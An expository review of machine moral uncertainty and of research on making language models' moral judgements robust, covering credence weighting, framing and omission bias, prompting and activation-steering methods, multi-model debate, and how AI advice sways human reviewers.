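Szabo and Modgil give each theory a reliability score for each action. Utilitarianism scores 0.1 for the left room, where its verdict depends on the forecast, and every other score is 1. In one version of their proposal, the adjusted credence is

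credence × reliability ÷ the sum of these products for all the theories

With initial credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the products for the left room are 0.06 and 0.4, so the adjusted credences are about 0.13 and 0.87. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The left room is worth 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room is worth 0 and 3. The left room scores 0.13 × 1 = 0.13 and the right scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO saves the patient.

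The original credences would have led to the same choice, with scores of 0.6 for the insulin and 1.2 for the patient's room. The adjustment would change the choice if the room's value under deontology were 1 instead of 3. FROBO would then save the insulin without the adjustment (0.6 against 0.4) but save the patient with the adjustment (0.4 against 0.13).

FROBO's limits do not seem to be evidence against utilitarianism. If they were, a robot with a faster processor in the same corridor should have more credence in utilitarianism than FROBO, even though both were given the same moral arguments. Someone who accepts Stenseke's view that a theory should not demand the impossible might count utilitarianism's difficulty against it, but that would lower both robots' credence in it. As Bales argued, a theory can be correct about what makes an act right and still be a bad decision procedure.

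FROBO's problem is a bad forecast, which it can correct without changing its credence in any theory. Suppose the insulin will save 40 people if the blockade continues and nobody if it ends. FROBO first estimates a 90% chance that the blockade will continue, which gives 36 expected lives saved. If its forecasts are often wrong, it might lower that chance to 50%. The insulin would then save an expected 20 people, so a utilitarian would still choose the left room. At 2%, it would save an expected 0.8, and the utilitarian would rescue the patient. If FROBO lowered its credence in utilitarianism instead, it would treat the 50% and 2% cases alike.

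Adjusting credences separately for each action can also reverse a ranking that all the theories share. Szabo and Modgil describe a second case with two kinds of utilitarianism. Under the first, the left room is worth 1 and the right 0. Under the second, they are worth 4 and 3. The left room is therefore better by 1 whichever theory is true. But the adjustment gives the second theory a weight of 0.4 for the left room and 0.87 for the right, so the right room scores higher, 2.61 to 2.2.

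Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In individual departments at the University of California, Berkeley, women had higher admission rates than men, but their overall rate was lower because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the result is not a problem. But the comparison seems to count against their conclusion, because the combined figure was the misleading one at Berkeley.

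Szabo and Modgil also use "credence" for the share of people who support a theory. In that sense, a slow processor would cut a 60% majority's influence to 13% for the left room. They do not claim that agents should adjust credences in either of the ways they describe, and their broader point that a machine should allow for its own unreliability is sound. Likewise, a rule banning vehicles from a park works well on ordinary days but should carry less weight when an ambulance needs to get in.

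### How biased intuitions distort credences

All these methods start from credences. MacAskill and colleagues say little about what credences people ought to have, and Ecoffet and Lehman let the designer choose them or take them from a survey. Either source can contain the biases the methods are supposed to handle.

Suppose a designer starts with equal credence in the two theories from the trolley table. People tell her that the agent should do nothing, and she treats this intuition as evidence. She thinks people would have it with a probability of 80% if deontology were correct and 20% if utilitarianism were. By Bayes' rule, her credence in deontology should rise to

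0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

Doing nothing then has an expected choiceworthiness of −1.0 and pulling the lever −1.2, so her machine does nothing. But if omission bias had a 60% chance of giving people the same intuition even if utilitarianism were correct, her credence should rise only to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. Pulling the lever now scores −1.43 and doing nothing −2.14, so the machine should pull the lever.

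She can't get the 60% figure from trolley cases, because the two theories disagree about whether reluctance to pull the lever is a bias. Vaccination provides better evidence, since a vaccine doesn't harm one child to help another. If people are still reluctant to vaccinate, some of their reluctance to pull the lever probably has the same source.

The order of survey questions can also distort credences. Question order affected how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, but not in their second. A designer who relied on one survey would not know whether its question order had mattered.

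### Uncertainty in language models' answers

A designer might hope to take credences from a language model instead, since it has learned from far more moral argument than any survey could collect. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) measured how certain 28 models were about moral choices. They wrote 687 clear cases, such as whether a driver should slow down for a pedestrian or accelerate, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. (Lee and colleagues later turned the ambiguous cases into mirrored frames.) Each case had two actions to choose between, and the researchers asked about it in six ways, using three wordings and both orders of the actions.

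They measured uncertainty with entropy:

H = −Σ *p* × log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model chooses an action. Entropy is zero if the model always makes the same choice and highest if it splits evenly between the two actions.

A model's answers can split evenly for different reasons. One model might always help the mother under three of the six question forms and always refuse under the other three. Another might help her half the time under every form. Both have the same entropy when the answers are averaged across the six forms, but only the first model's answers depend on the form of the question. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also measured entropy within each form and how much the answers differed between forms.

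Most of the 2023 models, which are now long out of date, chose the common-sense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear cases, partly because their answers depended on the wording. Others had definite preferences in ambiguous cases, and agreement was especially strong among GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2.

Even a perfect measurement of this kind would not show a model's credence in an ethical theory. A model might split its answers evenly because it gives weight to two theories that disagree, because it follows one theory that rates the options equally, or because it doesn't understand the question. A model that always refuses to help the mother may have learned to avoid the subject.

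Later studies have used other measures. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) had four models rate how firmly they held their choices, and repeated the choices three times to check the ratings. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses the 2023 scenarios to measure how often two AI agents choose the same action. Two agents choosing at random would agree about 49% of the time. High agreement wouldn't show that either agent was certain or right, since models trained on similar text may share the same bias.

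## Methods for making machine moral reasoning more robust

A useful definition of robust moral reasoning is that a machine's verdict stays the same when irrelevant features of a case change, and changes when relevant features change enough to matter. The second condition is needed because two AI agents, or two answers from the same machine, can agree and both be wrong. A robust triage assistant would give a patient the same place in the queue whatever order the nurse typed the symptoms in, and would move the patient up if their breathing got worse.

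*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applies a similar definition to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Changing the punctuation, the wording or the name of a tool should not alter what the agent does, but changing something morally relevant may. The researchers tested nine models on three simulated dilemmas and treated robustness as a property of the whole system, including its settings. Changing only the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, could change the rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. A hospital that tests a model at one temperature and runs it at another may therefore learn little from the test.

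### Why consistency is not enough

A triage program that ranks patients alphabetically by surname gives the same ranking however their symptoms are worded. But the ranking also stays the same when a patient has a heart attack, so the program fails the second part of the definition. That part would not rule out a program that has learned the severity scale backwards and treats the least ill first. Its ranking doesn't depend on the nurse's wording, and it responds whenever a patient's condition changes, but it always moves the patient in the wrong direction.

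To catch the backwards program, testers need some cases with known answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* offers a minimal standard: the agent should aim for an option that everyone with a stake in the decision prefers and every relevant authority explicitly permits. The researchers combine this measure with three others in a geometric mean, so that high scores can't fully make up for a low one. Three scores of 1 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.78 but a geometric mean of 0.56. The standard doesn't help with real dilemmas, though, because the people involved want different things.

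Results also depend on what testers compare. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), eight models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. Irrelevant changes often altered how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. Verdicts seem less stable. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), adding morally irrelevant material shifted models' judgements by 30% or more in some cases.

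These results are compatible, since a model could list the same considerations each time and weigh them differently. It could also list the wrong considerations every time. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and Guyot (2025) hid the relevant features of a case among irrelevant details, and several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. The paper on the 1,000-case test acknowledges that such tests are better at detecting failures than at certifying success.

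### Asking both ways before answering

Mirrored frames can be part of an adviser as well as a way to test it. A hospital could build the following check into its system:

1. Write a mirrored version of the case, in which doing nothing leads to the other outcome.
2. Put the two versions to the model in separate conversations.
3. Translate each answer into an outcome, such as "the patient has surgery".
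4. If the outcomes match, give the advice. If they don't, give no advice and refer the case to a person.

In the surgery example, "do not cancel" leads to surgery and "do not arrange" leads to no surgery, so a doctor would decide.

The main drawback is the number of referrals. On the difficult dilemmas in OMIT, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the check would have referred about 15% of cases with GPT-4o and 56% with Gemma 3 12B. A hospital with 200 such cases a week would have to review about 29 with GPT-4o and 112 with Gemma. Ordinary cases should produce fewer referrals, because models give contradictory answers less often when the choice is easier.

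Passing the check is weak evidence of good judgement, since a model that answered at random would pass half the time. The hospital could add two questions with the opposite wording, such as whether to keep the booking instead of whether to cancel it. A model that answered at random would then pass only one time in eight.

While a referred case waits for a doctor, an operation that is already booked goes ahead, and a patient without a booking doesn't get one. A slow review would therefore bring back the preference for inaction that the check should remove. The hospital needs a deadline for reviews and enough doctors to meet it.

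The check also works only if someone can write an equivalent version of the case. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5 do this for about three cents a dilemma, but they dropped 19 dilemmas because neither option was clearly inaction. Split-second acts such as swerving are awkward to mirror because they aren't scheduled.

A rewritten case can keep the same people and outcomes but still change something relevant. For example, if a booking reflects a surgeon's judgement, an adviser could be right to answer "no" both times, and the check would refer the case to a doctor unnecessarily. The adviser could also be following a defensible rule against causing harm. In that case, the referral at least lets a person decide whether the rule applies.

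If a system gives the same answer when the default option is changed, this shows only that the default made no difference. Labels, point of view and the order of the options need to be checked separately. Testing every combination of three features with two settings each takes eight versions of the question, so a hospital would probably do this only for high-stakes decisions.

### Asking the model to reason first

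The hospital would have fewer cases to refer if the model were more consistent to begin with. Lee and colleagues tried four prompts on the eight models in their main test, again asking about the two frames separately:

- **Reason first:** think step by step, then answer.
- **Principle first:** state a general moral position without using "yes", "no" or the verb in the question, then apply it.
- **Argue the opposite:** give a tentative answer, make the strongest case against it in one sentence, then give a final answer.
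- **Imagine the reverse:** give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed and judge it afresh, then answer the original question.

The averages across the eight models were:

| Prompt | "No" twice (omission bias) | "Yes" twice (action bias) | Frame-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Reason first | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
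| Argue the opposite | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the reverse | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning before answering cut omission bias by 16 points but raised action bias by 8, so consistency rose by only 8 points. Stating a principle before answering had a smaller effect, and an increase in action bias again offset about half of the reduction in omission bias.

Some models became less consistent. Llama 3.1 70B was initially the most consistent of the eight, at 84.4%, but asking it to reason before answering lowered this to 74.8%, mainly because its action bias rose from 4.6% to 16.5%. Asking Qwen3.5 27B to state a principle before answering raised its consistency to 89.4%, the best result in the experiment. But the same prompt made Llama 3.1 8B answer "no" twice in 89.6% of pairs, up from 49.1%. Developers therefore need to test a prompt on the model they intend to use.

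Lee and colleagues think the order of reasoning and answering matters, because if a model answers "no" before it reasons, its reasoning may only defend that answer. In one of their dilemmas, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. Without reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B answered "no" both when asked whether to report the colleague and when asked whether to withdraw a report already in progress. When it reasoned first, it considered the harm to the patients in both versions, and chose not to report the colleague in the first and to withdraw the report in the second.

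The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The researchers looked for moral principles in the reasoning about 517 pairs that had originally shown omission bias. Principles or similar language appeared in 61% of the pairs that became consistent and 45% of those that did not change, but also in 62% of those that switched to action bias. Talking about principles seems to make a model more willing to act, whether or not acting fits the principle.

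The prompt to imagine the reverse is the closest to a consistency check, but it had the worst results, raising Gemini 2.0 Flash's omission bias from 6.3% to 68.3%. A hospital can't replace a second conversation with a prompt that asks the model to imagine one.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had more success with the opposite frame in *DeFrame*, though they were trying to reduce discrimination, not omission bias. They give the example of a model that responds differently to "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". With their method, the model answers a question, rewrites the question in the opposite frame, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly and revises its answer. This takes four calls to the model for each question.

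Lim and colleagues measured how much a model's bias differs between positive and negative wording. On BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, their method reduced this difference by an average of 92% across eight models. But the BBQ questions they used leave out the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is always "unknown", and any method that makes a model more cautious will score well. They did not test moral dilemmas, where too much caution may be the problem.

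### Changing the model's internal states

Developers with access to a model's inner workings can change how it processes a question instead of changing the question itself. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which researchers treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Framing the same question differently moves its point. If similar frames always move the point in roughly the same direction, developers can remove that direction from the model's representations without retraining the model.

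Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, developed a method of this kind called VALIGN. It begins with a prompt that tells the model to step back from the urgency, vividness and emotional pull of a description and let its core values guide it. The method then adds a direction *w*, which the researchers obtain by asking the model what values it bases its decisions on and recording its internal state. Finally, it removes four directions, *v*₁ to *v*₄, in which the state moves most when a description becomes more vivid or emphasises short-term or long-term consequences. For an internal state *h*, the result is

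new state = (*h* + α*w*) − Σ [(*h* + α*w*) · *v*ᵢ] *v*ᵢ

where α sets how strongly the method pushes the model towards its stated values.

Consider a two-dimensional example with one framing direction, *v*, which points along the first axis. Suppose α*w* is (0, 2) and a plain description puts the model in state (3, 4). Adding α*w* gives (3, 6), and setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 6). If a vivid description puts the model in state (5, 4), the same steps also give (0, 6), which removes the difference between the two descriptions.

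Hwang and colleagues tested three small models on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They slanted each description towards the option that the model had originally rejected, and counted how often it changed its decision:

| Model | Without VALIGN | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 21.1% |

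Simpler prompts, which asked for an objective evaluation or for reasoning before the decision, made the models change their decisions more often. Reasoning had made the same Llama model somewhat more consistent on OMIT, so its effect seems to depend on the kind of frame.

The results in the table pool all four kinds of case, so they don't show how well VALIGN works on moral dilemmas. Hwang and colleagues found that, without VALIGN, descriptions of the dilemmas that emphasised a particular value reversed 33–43% of decisions, compared with 12–14% for ordinary paraphrases. The other frames had little more effect than a paraphrase, except that Qwen was also sensitive to timing.

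Some of the reversals may have been reasonable. In one of the researchers' examples, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". An AI judge rated the rewritten cases highly for preserving the facts, but many readers would read these phrases as different assessments of the post.

It is also unclear whether a model with VALIGN responds properly to relevant changes. The method removes the direction that separates short-term from long-term descriptions, but what someone ought to do can depend on whether a harm will occur next week or in ten years. A low rate of reversals can't show whether the model still takes timing into account.

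*CogBias* describes an experiment on reducing cognitive bias in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut. They averaged the differences between the internal states that the paired prompts produced, then subtracted a multiple of this average from each model's internal states while it answered other questions. This reduced bias scores by 26–32%.

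However, random directions worked nearly as well as the ones the researchers had calculated. Much of the improvement may therefore come from disturbing the model, since a model that answers more randomly can look less biased. Targeting the group of biases that includes status quo bias also lowered Qwen's performance on 25 ordinary benchmarks by an average of 19 percentage points, although Llama lost less than one point. The researchers did not test the method on moral dilemmas.

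### The veil of ignorance

VALIGN ties a model more closely to the values it already reports, whatever they are. Other researchers have looked for procedures to make a model's verdicts more impartial. The best known is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for a society without knowing what their position in it will be.

In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine that they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a dilemma. This made them more likely to favour the greater good when they later judged the dilemma. In 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues had people choose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping members of their group. People who didn't know their position in the group were more likely to choose a principle that prioritised the worst-off.

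Both experiments tested people, but a designer could put the same question to a machine. In the trolley problem, someone equally likely to be any of the six people on the tracks has a 5/6 chance of dying if the trolley hits the five and a 1/6 chance if it hits the one. These chances don't depend on which way the trolley is already heading, so the procedure favors saving the five in both mirrored frames.

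The veil of ignorance achieves this consistency by ignoring who causes the death. Foot's objection to running over the person on the narrow road depends on who causes it, so a designer who adopts the veil takes a side in the dispute over doing and allowing harm. The veil also doesn't determine what to aim for. It led people towards the greatest total benefit in the first experiment and towards helping the worst-off in the second, where they had different options.

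Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral adviser that would be disinterested, unemotional and consistent, and would apply each user's own principles within limits set by experts. Liu, Moore and colleagues object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022) that people are never free of bias when they enter their principles, and that their values change with experience. A user who had just watched a video of police violence might give justice more weight than they would have a week earlier. The adviser would apply either set of principles consistently, but the user's inconsistency would remain in the principles they entered.

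Liu and colleagues also argue that people need some flexibility to respond to new situations, and that designers shouldn't treat all variation as a fault. This is a good reason to let a verdict depend on relevant details, but hardly a reason to let it depend on whether someone describes the same outcome as 200 survivors or 400 deaths.

### Do groups of models correct one another?

If one model's verdict is unreliable, a developer might have several models discuss the case. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, using GPT-4.1 and five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Each model rated how acceptable it would be to harm someone for the greater good, from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and each copy gave a private rating at the end.

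In groups, models rated it more acceptable than they did alone to directly harm one person to save more people, such as by pushing someone in front of a trolley. Group discussion raised the odds of a higher rating by about 80% on average, although the change for GPT-4.1 was statistically significant only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as pulling a lever.

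Groups of people also tend to become more utilitarian. One study attributed this to greater sensitivity to consequences, but the explanation for the models is less clear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that the groups of models became more impartial overall, but five of their six estimates for individual models are in the opposite direction. The models working alone also had no equivalent of the six rounds of discussion, so some of the change may come from longer reasoning rather than from interaction with other models.

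A hospital that used three copies of the model instead of one could get a different policy on harming patients without having chosen it, since the copies had no facts that the single model lacked. A utilitarian could call the new ratings a correction, but copies of one model tend to share its biases, so they are unlikely to correct those biases.

Different models can start a debate with different moral verdicts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes debates in which pairs of models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families judged everyday conflicts. Before any debate, GPT judged the narrator not at fault in 79–85% of cases, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini. Most pairs agreed immediately. As the title indicates, the rules of the debate affected the result.

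A hospital that has models debate a case might therefore learn more from their first answers than from their consensus. If two different models disagree before seeing each other's answers, the hospital can refer the case to a doctor. It would miss that disagreement if it looked only at the consensus.

### Can human reviewers catch the errors?

These checks all rely on a person to decide the cases that the machine can't, and the machine may influence that person. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers supported the sacrifice in some conversations and opposed it in others, depending on the wording or on chance. The researchers then showed each participant one of six such answers before asking for a verdict on a trolley problem.

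The advice moved people's verdicts towards whatever it recommended, and it reversed the majority view on pushing a stranger off a bridge. Its effect was similar whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor", so telling people that advice comes from a machine offers little protection against its influence.

Most participants did not notice the influence, and 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice. But the verdicts participants thought they would have reached alone still depended on which advice they had read. They recognized the influence more readily in others, estimating that only 67% of other participants would have reached the same verdict alone.

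The analysis covered only the 767 people, of 1,851 recruited, who could correctly identify both their adviser and its advice. The researchers had planned this restriction in advance, and it makes sense if the aim is to study advice that people have understood. The average effect on all users, including those who barely read the advice, may be smaller.

A larger follow-up, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), found in two studies with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice affected decisions about as much as expert advice did. Decisions based on negative emotions were harder to change, which suggests that the influence has limits. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced, but trust in AI made no difference, so a hospital couldn't prevent this influence simply by choosing reviewers who distrust AI.

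In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) studied whether people can recognise a machine's moral reasoning and whether they agree with it. Participants read verdicts and justifications from people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, and earned a small bonus each time they identified the source correctly. They were right 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one. Length, a lack of typing errors and little use of the first person helped participants identify the machine.

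In dilemmas about harming someone directly, participants agreed more often with the newer model's answers than with those written by people. Yet across all the dilemmas, they agreed less often with answers they believed came from a machine. Participants may have preferred the newer model's answers more for their verdicts than for the quality of their reasoning, because the model was less willing than people to sacrifice someone in the direct-harm dilemmas, and participants tended to reject arguments that mentioned saving lives.

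The experiment was published recently, but it used models that are several generations old and measured agreement rather than influence, so it doesn't show how far a current model could change a reviewer's mind. It suggests that reviewers who distrust machines won't judge machines' answers accurately, because participants also marked down human answers that they mistook for a machine's.

Krügel and colleagues considered having chatbots decline moral questions, but pointed out that a chatbot may not recognise a subtle dilemma as a moral question. They preferred to teach users about the limits of AI, for example by encouraging them to ask for opposing arguments. A hospital can also have its reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's answer, so that the answer can't influence their verdict and any disagreement is visible.

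An advantage of the consistency check is that it refers cases to doctors without a recommendation that could sway them. The cases that pass the check are more worrying, because a machine that is consistently wrong looks reliable. The hospital could send a random sample of the passing cases to doctors without the machine's answer, telling half of the doctors that the operation is already booked and the other half that it is not. If both groups mostly choose surgery where the machine advises against it, the hospital has reason to investigate the machine. If doctors mostly choose surgery when told it is booked and decide against it when told it is not, they have the same bias.
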